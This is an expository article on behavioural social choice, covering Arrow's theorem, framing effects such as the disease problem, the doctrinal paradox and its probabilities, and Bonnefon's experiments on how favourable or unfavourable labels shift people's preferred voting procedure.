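# Behavioural social choice: how context and framing change votes and preferences over voting procedures

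## What social choice theory assumes about voters

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences or opinions into one collective decision. It covers elections, committee votes, verdicts by panels of judges and, in welfare economics, the ranking of whole distributions of income. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda worked on voting in France in the 1780s, and the subject took its modern form in 1951, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow published *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Most of the work since then is mathematical and concerns aggregation procedures, the rules for combining individual preferences or judgments. Theorists ask, for instance, whether a procedure can produce contradictory results or reward voters for misreporting what they want.

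Behavioural social choice compares social choice theory with evidence about how people actually vote and judge. Votes can shift with the wording of a question or with the other candidates on the ballot. Opinions on how to count the votes can also shift. In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) found that people changed their preferred procedure when he swapped favourable labels for unfavourable ones. Such findings bear on a necessary but seldom stated assumption of the mathematics, that the way voters are asked does not affect the ballots they submit.

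### Rankings, judgments and procedures

Arrow's model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes it, has a fixed set *X* of alternatives and a fixed, finite list of people. Each person *i* has a preference relation R*ᵢ*, where *x* R*ᵢ* *y* means that *i* likes *x* at least as much as *y*. Arrow required this relation to be connected (for any two alternatives, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (whoever likes *x* at least as much as *y*, and *y* at least as much as *z*, likes *x* at least as much as *z*). Each person therefore ranks the alternatives from best to worst, with ties allowed. A profile lists everyone's rankings, and an aggregation procedure is a function *f* that assigns a collective preference to each profile. Three alternatives allow 13 different rankings, so three voters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. Arrow wanted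 a procedure that would work for every possible profile, since a group normally picks its procedure before it knows what its members will want.

The obvious way to combine voters' rankings is pairwise majority, which compares alternatives two at a time and favours the one more voters prefer. Condorcet showed that this can produce a cycle. If voter 1 ranks three options A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Arrow's theorem generalises this problem. With more than two alternatives, no procedure can always produce a ranking, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is discussed separately below.

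People also vote on whether statements are true. Judgment aggregation is the branch of the theory that studies how to combine several people's yes/no judgments on logically connected statements. *Judgment aggregation* (List and Puppe, 2007) surveys a version in which each person submits a judgment set, which contains the statements they accept. The set must be consistent, meaning its statements could all be true together, and complete, meaning it accepts or rejects every statement on the agenda. A profile again contains one such set per person, and a procedure again maps profiles to a collective result. Preference voting is a special case, because a ranking of candidates is a consistent set of answers to questions of the form "is *x* better than *y*?".

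### The input that nobody discusses

The symbol R*ᵢ* is indexed only by person. Anyone who uses it therefore assumes that voter *i* has one preference between *x* and *y*, and that this preference does not change with the wording of the ballot, the order in which the voter sees the options, or which other options are available.

Arrow himself drew attention to part of this in a presidential address to the Western Economic Association, *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981). He borrowed the logicians' word "extensionality" for the principle that a choice depends on the set of available options and not on how that set is described, and he thought it an element of rationality "so elementary that we hardly notice it". His example was a shopper whose income doubles at the same time as every price. The numbers in the budget change, but the shopper can afford the same baskets of goods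 as before, and economists take it for granted that the shopper buys the same one. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), called the same principle invariance and observed that theorists build it into the way they write down the options instead of stating it as a testable axiom. They also connected transitivity with independence from context, since a person with transitive preferences behaves as if each option had a value that doesn't depend on what else is available. A person who compares options by how much regret each might bring, given the alternative, need not behave that way.

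In Arrow's account, different profiles stand for different tastes and values that the same people might have had. If a voter's ranking changes with the wording of the ballot, the theorist can still enter the new ranking and apply the same procedure to the new profile. But the voters' tastes are, as far as anyone can tell, the same under both wordings. The two profiles therefore have an equal claim to be the electorate's preferences, and the model gives no way to choose between them.

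### Arrow's independence condition is about the procedure

Arrow's fourth condition, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", restricts the procedure. For any two profiles and any two alternatives *x* and *y*, if every person compares *x* with *y* in the same way in both profiles, then the procedure must rank *x* against *y* in the same way in both. A voter who changes her mind about A and C because B has become available does not violate this condition, although its name may suggest that she does.

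The encyclopedia's two profiles illustrate this. In Condorcet's profile above (ABC, BCA, CAB), voter 1 prefers A to C and the other two prefer C to A. In the profile BAC, CAB, BCA, B's position is different in every ranking, but each voter's preference between A and C is the same as before. Arrow's condition therefore requires the same collective ranking of A and C in both profiles. Pairwise majority satisfies this, since C wins two to one both times. The Borda count, which gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second, does not. A and C tie on three points each in Condorcet's profile, but C has three points and A has two in the other. The Borda count fails the condition even if every voter has completely fixed preferences, because it lets the position of B affect the comparison of A with C.

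The reverse can also happen. Suppose three voters choose by pairwise majority, first between A and C, and later among A, B and C. B is a poor imitation of A that nobody wants, but seeing it next to A makes A look better to voter 3.

| Voter | Ranking when the ballot lists A and C | Ranking when the ballot lists A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | A, C, B |
| 2 | C, A | C, A, B |
| 3 | C, A | A, C, B |

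C wins the first vote by two to one. In the second vote A beats C by two to one and beats B unanimously, so A wins. The arrival of a candidate whom everyone ranks last has changed the winner, yet the procedure satisfies Arrow's condition without exception: each time, the result for A and C depends only on how the three voters compare A with C. Voter 3 compares them differently on the two occasions, so the condition places no demand on the pair of results. What has failed is context-independence, a property of voters, and a procedure that meets Arrow's condition simply passes the failure on to the outcome. (Strictly, Arrow holds the set of alternatives fixed, so a longer ballot is a new problem in his framework and not a second profile of the old one.)

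Arrow contributed to the confusion about independence of irrelevant alternatives. To motivate the condition, he described an election in which a candidate dies after the polls close, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people felt about the dead candidate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, preferences stay the same in that story and only the feasible options change, whereas the condition compares cases in which preferences differ. Writers on individual choice have added to the confusion by using the same name for a condition on a single chooser.

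### The disease problem

The best-known evidence against invariance comes from Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. One group of 152 read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. Under the first, 200 people would be saved. Under the second, there was a one-third probability that all 600 would be saved and a two-thirds probability that nobody would. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option and 28 per cent chose the gamble.

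Another group, of 155 people, read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die. Under the other there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. This time 22 per cent chose the certain option and 78 per cent the gamble. The two groups faced the same pair of programmes, because saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. If each group had decided by majority vote, the first would have adopted the safe programme and the second the risky one, each by a large margin.

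A framing effect is a change of this kind, in judgment or choice, caused by how a problem is presented rather than by its content. Tversky and Kahneman traced theirs to two features of how people evaluate outcomes. First, people count gains and losses from a reference point, which depends on the wording. "Saved" leads them to compare outcomes with 600 deaths, and "die" leads them to compare outcomes with no deaths. Second, each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore seems more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure option, while losing 400 seems more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble.

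The gain/loss framing effect has held up, although many psychology results from that era and later have not. Students imagining an epidemic in a classroom are weak evidence on their own, but the effect has since been tested much more widely. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), reran 13 published effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 from the United States and 11 from elsewhere. Their version of the disease problem named the respondents' own country and dropped the word "Asian" from the description of the disease. Ten effects replicated consistently, including gain/loss framing. On the whole, the results differed little between countries or between online and laboratory participants.

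Education does not seem to reduce framing effects either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave problems of the same design to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Among the philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the first problem they saw was worded in terms of deaths, and 32 per cent when it was worded in terms of people saved. Among the others, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering, but this did not shrink the effect. Nor was it smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects.

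For moral judgments more broadly, McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of half a standard deviation when different people saw the different wordings. They also found evidence of publication bias, which usually inflates such averages. The direction of the effect is therefore about as well established as anything in the psychology of choice, but its typical size outside the disease problem is less certain.

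Switching answers between the two versions may not be a mistake. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss the psychologist David Mandel's proposal that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading the two versions describe different prospects, so switching is sensible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman object that each problem's wording was the same whether it came first or second, yet people's second answers drifted towards those typical of the opposite frame, as if the first problem had anchored them. If Mandel were right, experts, who presumably knew that the numbers were exact, should also have shown a smaller effect. The paper leaves room for other charitable readings, and these two objections don't rule them all out.

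The philosopher Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, draws a different lesson from the fact that framing effects have survived replication. Experiments on priming, in which a dirty desk or a picture of money supposedly changed people's moral judgments, have largely failed to replicate, and Knobe infers that judgments do not shift with every slight influence. In the disease problem, people may have two stable intuitions, one per wording, that contradict each other. Gold and List (2004) had already formalised this idea in *Framing as Path Dependence*. They argue that a presentation determines the order in which a person considers a series of propositions, and that the order can change the final decision only if the person's initial dispositions were implicitly inconsistent. This is a more serious problem for a theory of voting than random variation in judgments,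 because random variation cancels out in a large electorate, while a contradiction that most voters share does not.

### What "framing" covers

Researchers use the word for several manipulations, and they do not all threaten the standard model in the same way.

*Redescription* changes the words but not the facts. The disease problem is a pure example. In another, a study that Arrow reported in his address, 84 per cent of a group of physicians preferred surgery to radiation for certain cancers when they saw survival rates, and 50 per cent of another group did when they saw the corresponding death rates. A voter who responds differently to two such descriptions violates invariance.

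*A change of valence* replaces a positive description with a negative one, or the reverse. Sometimes both descriptions fit the same facts, as when beef that is 75 per cent lean is described as 25 per cent fat. People tend to rate an item higher under the positive label, which Piñon and Gambara, in *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, call attribute framing. But a change of valence can also change the facts. If four out of seven experts call an employee competent, and a researcher changes the word to "incompetent" but keeps the count, the new description fits a different employee. It is not inconsistent to treat the two employees differently. Bonnefon's relabelling was of this type, so it counts as framing only in a loose sense.

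*A change of context* keeps the wording of each option the same but changes either the other options available or which option the person sees first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a clear example in the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People rated throwing the switch on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating was 3.2 when they read this story first and 4.2 when they had just read one in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path. Context-dependent voting is the equivalent in elections, and voter 3 in the table above is an example.

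### The doctrinal paradox

All of this concerns the ballots people submit. But two reasonable procedures may produce different results from the same ballots, and a change in presentation can then affect which procedure a group chooses.

The classic example comes from law, where Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to the problem in 1986. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he did a certain thing and had an obligation not to do it. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only that he did it, and one accepts only that he had the obligation. A majority accepts each point, yet a majority holds that he is not liable.

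Bonnefon's experiments used a larger panel in a more ordinary setting. Seven evaluators say whether an employee is competent and whether he is motivated, and the firm must decide whether he is both. The last column follows from the other two.

| Evaluator | Competent? | Motivated? | Competent and motivated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | No | No |
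| 5 | No | Yes | No |
| 6 | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Yes votes** | **4 of 7** | **4 of 7** | **2 of 7** |

Under a premise-based procedure, the panel votes on each element separately and derives the conclusion from the results. Four of the seven evaluators find the employee competent and four find him motivated, so the panel concludes that he is both. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the panel votes once, on the whole statement. Two evaluators accept it and five reject it, so the panel concludes that he is not both competent and motivated. A doctrinal paradox is a set of consistent individual judgments, like this one, on which the two procedures give opposite results.

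The inconsistency appears only in the group's judgments, as in Condorcet's circle, and none of the seven has made a logical error. *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* (Bonnefon, 2011) describes the doctrinal paradox as a generalisation of Condorcet's, with logical consistency in place of transitivity. List and Puppe set out an impossibility theorem that also covers it, which Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 for agendas that contain two basic statements and a compound such as their conjunction. No procedure for such an agenda can at once accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, always return a consistent and complete set of collective judgments, treat all voters alike, and decide every statement by the same function of the votes on it.

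Both procedures have a drawback. Suppose evaluator 1 changes his mind and judges the employee incompetent. He still votes "no" on the whole statement, and nobody else has changed their view, so the conclusion-based verdict stays the same. The premise-based verdict flips, because the yes votes on competence drop to three. A premise-based procedure can therefore change the group's view on the whole statement even though no member's view on it has changed. This violates the counterpart of Arrow's independence condition for judgments, which requires the collective verdict on a statement to depend only on the individual verdicts on that statement. A conclusion-based procedure meets this requirement for the statement it decides, but it leaves the group with no official view on either element, and so no reasons to offer for its verdict.

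The table also shows how to restate the panel's judgments in negative words without changing their content. Saying that the employee is not both competent and motivated is the same as saying that he is incompetent *or* unmotivated, so every yes becomes a no, every no becomes a yes, and the "and" becomes an "or". Three of the seven evaluators then call him incompetent, three call him unmotivated, and five call him at least one of the two. The paradox remains, and each procedure gives the same verdict as before. Bonnefon instead swapped "competent" for "incompetent" and left the yeses and noes where they were, which keeps the pattern of votes but applies it to the opposite quality.

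For the employee, much depends on a decision that has nothing to do with him. Bonnefon (2011) notes that whoever can choose the procedure in such a case can choose the outcome.

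## How often the choice of procedure changes the result

The choice of procedure affects the outcome only when the available procedures give different results. When they give the same result, a label may lead people to switch procedures, but the group's decision stays the same. Research on elections suggests that procedures give different results fairly rarely. Research on the doctrinal paradox suggests that such differences could be common there, but that research relies on probability models and very little data.

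### The impartial culture

In theory, the best choice by one voting procedure can easily be the worst by another (Popov, Popova and Regenwetter, 2014, *Consensus in organizations*). To say how often this happens, a theorist has to assume a distribution of voters' preferences. The most common assumption has been the impartial culture, in which every possible ranking is equally likely. With five candidates, for example, a simulation gives each voter one of the 5! = 120 strict rankings at random. In such simulations, just under 9 per cent of large electorates with three candidates have no Condorcet winner (a candidate who beats every other in pairwise votes). With five candidates, about a quarter have none.

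In their status report *Behavioural social choice*, Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues (2009) object that an impartial culture is exactly tied, with half the population preferring each candidate in any pair. An odd number of voters with strict preferences can never reproduce that tie, so chance decides each pairwise contest, and the results may well form a cycle. They call any population with such a tie a "culture of indifference" and argue that real electorates are not like this.

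If a population departs even slightly from a tie, a large enough sample will almost always show the same majority as the population. If 51 per cent prefer A to B, for example, a random sample of 101 voters will show a majority for B about two times in five, but a sample of 100,000 will almost never do so. The group had already proved this for pairwise majority, and their 2009 paper extended the proof to every scoring rule, meaning any procedure that awards points by position on the ballot, such as the Borda count or plurality voting (one vote each, most votes wins). In a large electorate, two procedures will therefore agree if and only if they agree in the underlying population. Whether they do cannot be settled mathematically, so Regenwetter and colleagues examined ballots.

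### Eight presidential elections

The American Psychological Association elects its president by the Hare system. Voters rank the candidates, and the count repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each. Ranked ballots can also be recounted under other procedures. Regenwetter et al. (2007), in *The unexpected empirical consensus among consensus methods*, recounted the ballots from the 1998 to 2001 elections, and the 2009 paper added those from 2002 to 2005. Each election had five candidates and roughly 20,000 voters.

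The ballots contain partial rankings, which can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose a voter ranks A first and B second, and leaves C, D and E unranked. On the weak-order reading, she prefers A to B, prefers both to the other three, and is indifferent among those three. The mathematician William Zwicker suggested a stricter reading, on which she has expressed only a preference for A over B. If a voter names just one candidate, she prefers that candidate to the other four on the weak-order reading, but has expressed no preference on Zwicker's.

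To test how much the results depended on chance, the researchers used a bootstrap. They drew 10,000 random samples with replacement from the actual ballots, each as large as the original electorate, and recounted every sample by pairwise majority, Borda and plurality. The proportion of samples that give a particular result measures how robust that result is to small accidents of turnout, voting and counting.

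No majority cycle appeared in any of the eight elections, with a confidence near 100 per cent on either reading. The three procedures also agreed on the winner far more often than simulated electorates would suggest:

| Electorate | Probability that all three pick the same winner, weak-order reading | Same, Zwicker's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all rankings (ties allowed) equally likely | 0.46 | – |
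| Simulated, all partial rankings equally likely | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 1998, 2000, 2001, 2002, 2003, 2004 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 1999 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2005 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

The two exceptions differ in kind. In 1999, candidate 4 won most often under all three procedures and both readings, so the procedures did not really disagree. But the contest was close enough that, on the weak-order reading, the procedures picked different winners in about a fifth of the samples, nearly always because plurality differed from the other two.

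The procedures did disagree in the 2005 election. On the weak-order reading, in almost every sample, candidate 2 won by pairwise majority and by Borda, while candidate 1 won by plurality. The result on Zwicker's reading is unclear because the figures in the paper's in-press version conflict. One table lists candidate 1 as the plurality winner there too, but another gives a 0.70 probability that plurality and pairwise majority pick the same person. Single-name ballots may explain why the reading matters so much, since they can decide a plurality contest on one reading and drop out on the other.

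Procedures that agreed on the winner sometimes ranked the other candidates differently. In 1998 every count put candidate 3 first, but on the weak-order reading candidate 5 came last by Borda and, in most samples, second by plurality. The choice of procedure would therefore have mattered to an organisation that wanted a shortlist of two.

One clear disagreement in eight elections is not negligible, but all eight come from a single professional body. Later data point the same way for large elections. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) found in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* that disagreement between methods becomes more likely as an election approaches a tie, which fits the argument about cultures of indifference. According to *BallotRank* (2026), every contest in a dataset covering almost all Scottish council elections of 2012,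 2017 and 2022 had a Condorcet winner. But only 73.62 per cent of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service had one. A poll can lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie as well as a cycle, and small groups tie more often. Committees and hiring panels are probably more like those polls than like Scottish wards.

### What the 2009 paper does not argue

Later writers sometimes credit the 2009 status report by Regenwetter and colleagues with a criticism it does not make. In *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, a model of how presentation order affects approval ballots, Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026) write that the report faults standard models for presupposing "stable and context-independent evaluations" when the evidence shows context sensitivity and framing effects. The report's abstract does describe "standard assumptions" as violated, but these concern how preferences are distributed across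 an electorate, above all the impartial culture. Framing comes up in the glossary, where a change in the wording of a survey question illustrates the term "cognitive bias".

Both readings of the psychologists' elections assume that a voter who ranks A above B prefers A to B. The bootstrap varies only which voters are in the sample, so resampling ballots cast under one wording cannot show how people would have voted under another. A reworded ballot might change the winner under all three procedures at once, and the procedures would still agree with each other.

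The 2009 paper does have a criticism of psychologists, but it concerns how they summarise their data. Researchers often report which option most participants chose in each pair and then look for a theory that predicts those majority choices. Regenwetter and colleagues invented three people choosing among three gambles:

- A pays $73 with a 90 per cent chance and $90.50 otherwise.
- B pays $20 with an 85 per cent chance and $385 otherwise.
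- C pays $65 with an 85 per cent chance and $130 otherwise.

All three people follow cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, but they weigh probabilities and money differently from one another. Their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, so majorities choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is Condorcet's cycle. Nobody who follows cumulative prospect theory can have cyclic preferences, but a rival theory, the priority heuristic, predicts all three majority choices. A researcher who looked only at those majorities would therefore pick the priority heuristic, even though none of the three people follows it.

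The paper suggests that this problem may have damaged some well-known results, though it says it is too early to tell. The problem does not affect the disease problem, because each group made one choice between two options. If the two groups are alike, the shift there was so large that at least half of the people must switch with the wording.

### The odds of a doctrinal paradox

Collective results can go wrong through the doctrinal paradox as well as through majority cycles. In the employee example from the previous section, the paradox occurs when a majority judges the employee competent and a majority judges the employee motivated, but no majority judges the employee to be both. List (2002) calculated how likely this is in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, published in 2005 as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*.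 Each evaluator holds one of four judgment sets: competent and motivated, competent only, motivated only, or neither. List assigned each set a probability that is the same for every evaluator, and assumed that evaluators judge independently.

Suppose first that the four sets are equally likely, which is the impartial culture for judgments. Each evaluator then calls the employee competent with probability 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so a panel with an odd number of members is equally likely to have a majority for or against competence. The same is true of motivation, independently of competence, so both elements win a majority with probability 0.25. On average only a quarter of evaluators accept both elements, so in a large panel a majority almost never accepts the whole statement, and the paradox occurs with probability close to 0.25.

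In a panel of three, the probability that at least two members accept both elements is 0.156. The premise-based and conclusion-based procedures then give the same result, that the employee meets both. The premise-based procedure gives this result with probability 0.25, so the probability of a paradox is 0.25 − 0.156, or about 0.094.

Now suppose that only 1 per cent of evaluators would reject both elements, and that the other three sets have a probability of 0.33 each. An evaluator accepts "competent" with probability 0.66, "motivated" with probability 0.66, and both with probability 0.33. None of these is close to one half. As the panel grows, the actual proportions settle near the expected ones, two clearly above half and one clearly below, and the probability of a paradox tends to 1. List's calculations show how quickly this happens, and how differently other cases behave:

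| Probability of accepting both / first only / second only / neither | 3 people | 11 people | 31 people | 101 people | 1,001 people | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.26 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 0.24 / 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.49 / 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1 |
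| 0.51 / 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.91 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 1 |

The limiting probabilities matter little for a panel of ordinary size. The fourth and fifth rows differ by two points of probability, moved from "neither" to "both". In the limit, this shift takes the probability of a paradox from one to zero, but it would make little difference for an 11-person panel. The left-hand columns are the relevant ones for courts and committees, and there the probability of a paradox ranges from about one in ten to about three in five.

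The law of large numbers makes cycles rare in large electorates, but it can make doctrinal paradoxes common because the conditions for a paradox are much easier to meet. For a cycle among three options to become certain in a large electorate, each of the three rankings in Condorcet's example must be more common than its own reversal (or each must be less common), and none of the three differences may be as large as the other two combined. Starting from an impartial culture, even a tiny shift in probability from one of those three rankings to another makes cycles disappear in a large electorate. If all judgment sets are equally likely at first, a tiny shift from "neither" to "both" makes the paradox certain in a large electorate.

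List found a similar contrast by assuming that there is a right answer and that people are slightly better than chance at finding it. With three options to rank, cycles then vanish as the group grows. With two elements that are both true, the paradox becomes certain as the group grows if members judge each element correctly with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.71 (the square root of one half). At 0.6, for example, a majority gets each element right, but only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of members get both right. To avoid the paradox, members must judge each element correctly with a probability above about 0.79 when there are three elements and 0.93 when there are ten. If any element is false, a large group of better-than-chance judges will reject it and the paradox disappears.

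### How far to trust these probabilities

How often the paradox occurs depends heavily on how each person's two judgments are related. In the case where it is almost certain, 97 per cent of the evaluators who think the employee incompetent think him motivated, compared with 50 per cent of those who think him competent. That population is unusual, because evaluators who like an employee probably tend to rate him highly on both. List notes that the paradox could not arise if each person judged both elements correctly or both incorrectly.

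Short of that extreme, positive correlation protects groups with large majorities on each element but does little for those that are narrowly divided. If 66 per cent accept each element, a correlation of about 0.3 is enough for more than half to accept both. If 55 per cent accept each, the correlation has to be about 0.8.

Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, relaxed List's assumption that everyone has the same probabilities. In their model, an adversary assigns each person a probability distribution from a permitted set to make the paradox as likely or as unlikely as possible, and chance then determines the judgments. They proved that, under mild conditions, the probability of a paradox is zero, falls exponentially as the group grows, falls in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or does not approach zero. If every permitted distribution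 gives a probability of at least 0.64 to accepting both elements, the probability of a paradox falls exponentially. If the set contains the equal distribution and one close to List's extreme case (0.04 for "neither" and 0.32 for each of the others), the probability does not approach zero, whatever the adversary does.

We do not know which of these describes real panels. Liu and Xia point out that the obvious places to look, such as courts, decide few cases and have sensitive records. List's one anecdote is from 1990, when Californians voted on three environmental propositions, accepting two and rejecting one. In a sample of the ballots, fewer than 6 per cent of voters had voted for that combination. A separate vote on the whole package would presumably have failed, though this was not a doctrinal paradox, because the propositions were not premises for any further verdict.

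## Bonnefon's experiments on framing and the preferred procedure

By the mid-2000s, lawyers, philosophers and economists had written a good deal about which procedure a group should use when the two give opposite verdicts on the same judgments, but almost nobody had asked ordinary people which one they would choose. The French psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon did so in three experiments with nearly 1,600 participants.

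### A coveted post or an unwanted one

In the earliest experiment, which Bonnefon reported in 2007 in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, 1,092 people responded to a short story. Seven administrators of a company must decide whether an employee will move to a new position, and the employee must accept their decision. The position requires someone both young and trilingual. Participants saw a table of the administrators' opinions, with the same pattern of yeses and noes as the seven evaluators' opinions on whether an employee was competent and motivated.

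Bonnefon varied two details of the story, and each participant read one of the four resulting versions. The position was either highly sought after or one that nobody wanted. The second requirement was either speaking three languages, which young people can easily do, or strong experience in team management, which they seldom have. He expected people to lean towards the procedure whose result was better for the employee. He also expected them to favour the premise-based procedure when the two requirements rarely go together, because people would then settle for a majority on each one.

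Participants read descriptions of both procedures side by side and marked two five-point scales. One measured preference, from 1 (definite agreement with the conclusion-based procedure) to 5 (definite agreement with the premise-based procedure). The other measured which procedure they found simpler.

| Position | Second requirement | People | Average preference (1–5) | Strictly preferred premise-based (4 or 5) |
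|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Trilingual | 290 | 2.6 | 35% |
| Unwanted | Management experience | 293 | 2.8 | 42% |
| Coveted | Trilingual | 253 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Coveted | Management experience | 256 | 3.1 | 52% |

The premise-based procedure gives the employee the job. About 51 per cent of participants strictly preferred that procedure when the job was a prize, and about 39 per cent did when it was a burden. This is a real difference but not a reversal. The four averages lie within half a point of one another, and the highest is barely above the midpoint of the scale.

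Bonnefon also reported how much of the variation in preferences each factor accounted for, after allowing for the others. The figure was 0.16 for perceived simplicity, about ten times the 0.015 for the desirability of the post (which he called polarity), and 0.005 for the compatibility of the requirements. Participants generally found the conclusion-based procedure simpler, since it needs one judgment from each administrator instead of two, and the simpler they found it, the more they favoured it.

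That ratio probably overstates the role of simplicity. Bonnefon controlled whether the post in the story was a coveted one, but he only measured how simple each procedure seemed, and he did so on the same page as the preference. People who already like a procedure may well call it simple, so the share of 0.16, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, could come from influence in either direction. The effect of polarity is small, at a quarter of a standard deviation, but the direction of influence is not in doubt. The size of that effect also depends on the contrast Bonnefon chose, and a story that ended with a prison sentence might have moved people further.

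In his 2011 review, Bonnefon described the compatibility result more strongly than his own figures support. He wrote that participants preferred the conclusion-based procedure when the administrators wanted someone young and trilingual, and the premise-based one when they wanted someone young and experienced. But participants who read about management experience gave an average rating of about 2.9, slightly on the conclusion-based side, and fewer than half of them strictly preferred the premise-based procedure. It is safer to say that incompatible requirements made the premise-based procedure a little less unpopular.

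### The same people with two sets of labels

Each of Bonnefon's 2007 participants saw only one version of the story, so he could not tell whether any individual would switch procedures. Changing the polarity also changed the facts of the case, since an employee who will be sent to a bad job has different interests from one who will be promoted. In a paper published online in 2009 and in print in 2010, Bonnefon therefore gave the same people two versions of the problem. He left out the consequences and conveyed the good or bad news through the judgments themselves.

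Third-year psychology students recruited the participants as part of a course. Each student listed adults who were not studying psychology, including relatives, and randomly drew one man and one woman from the list. These samples were more varied than the usual student samples. In one sample, 38 per cent were students and 18 per cent had not finished high school.

The experiment on "and" had 260 participants. They saw the table of seven experts' opinions on whether an employee was competent and motivated, and below it two short arguments, one for the premise-based verdict and one for the conclusion-based verdict. Participants rated their agreement with each argument on a five-point scale, which Bonnefon coded from −2 to +2, and then chose one of the two verdicts. After two unrelated tasks, a personality test and a probability problem, they filled in the questionnaire again with "incompetent"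 and "unmotivated" in place of "competent" and "motivated".

The experiment on "or" had 244 new participants and the same sequence of tasks. In its table, only three experts found the employee competent and only three found him motivated, but five found him at least one of the two. The premise-based procedure therefore rejects the statement that he is competent or motivated, but the conclusion-based procedure accepts it.

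Bonnefon's index of each person's procedural preference is their agreement with the premise-based argument minus their agreement with the conclusion-based argument. A positive index means the person leans towards the premise-based procedure.

| Statement about the employee | Agreement with premise-based argument | Agreement with conclusion-based argument | Index | Chose premise-based verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
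| Competent and motivated | +0.30 | −0.04 | +0.34 | 61% |
| Incompetent and unmotivated | +0.13 | +0.15 | −0.02 | 45% |
| Competent or motivated | +0.23 | +0.39 | −0.16 | 43% |
| Incompetent or unmotivated | +0.50 | +0.03 | +0.47 | 56% |

Negative labels moved people away from the premise-based procedure in the "and" experiment and towards it in the "or" experiment. (Bonnefon reported the choices in the "or" experiment the other way round, as 57 and 44 per cent for the conclusion-based verdict.) In both experiments, though, people tended to prefer the procedure that accepted the statement when the labels were positive and the one that rejected it when the labels were negative.

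All four changes in agreement were statistically significant, though only narrowly in the "and" experiment, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03. They were clearly significant in the "or" experiment, and the changes in the final verdict were clearly significant in both experiments.

### How much of a reversal it was

Bonnefon's 2009 abstract describes procedural preferences as "upturned" by the labels. In each experiment the index did change sign, and the majority verdict changed with it, but the shifts were small. The index can run from −4 to +4, and the labels moved it by 0.36 points in the "and" experiment and by 0.63 in the "or" experiment. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3, so people differed from one another far more than the labels shifted their ratings.

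One side of the "and" reversal is hardly a preference, since an index of −0.02 means that participants found the two arguments about equally convincing. The verdicts are similarly weak evidence of a preference. A sample of 260 has a margin of error of about six points, so the 45 per cent who chose the premise-based verdict under negative labels could easily come from an evenly split population. The 44 per cent in the "or" experiment is only slightly stronger evidence. The data support a shift from a modest preference to roughly none in the "and" experiment, and from a slight preference one way to a modest preference the other way in the "or" experiment.

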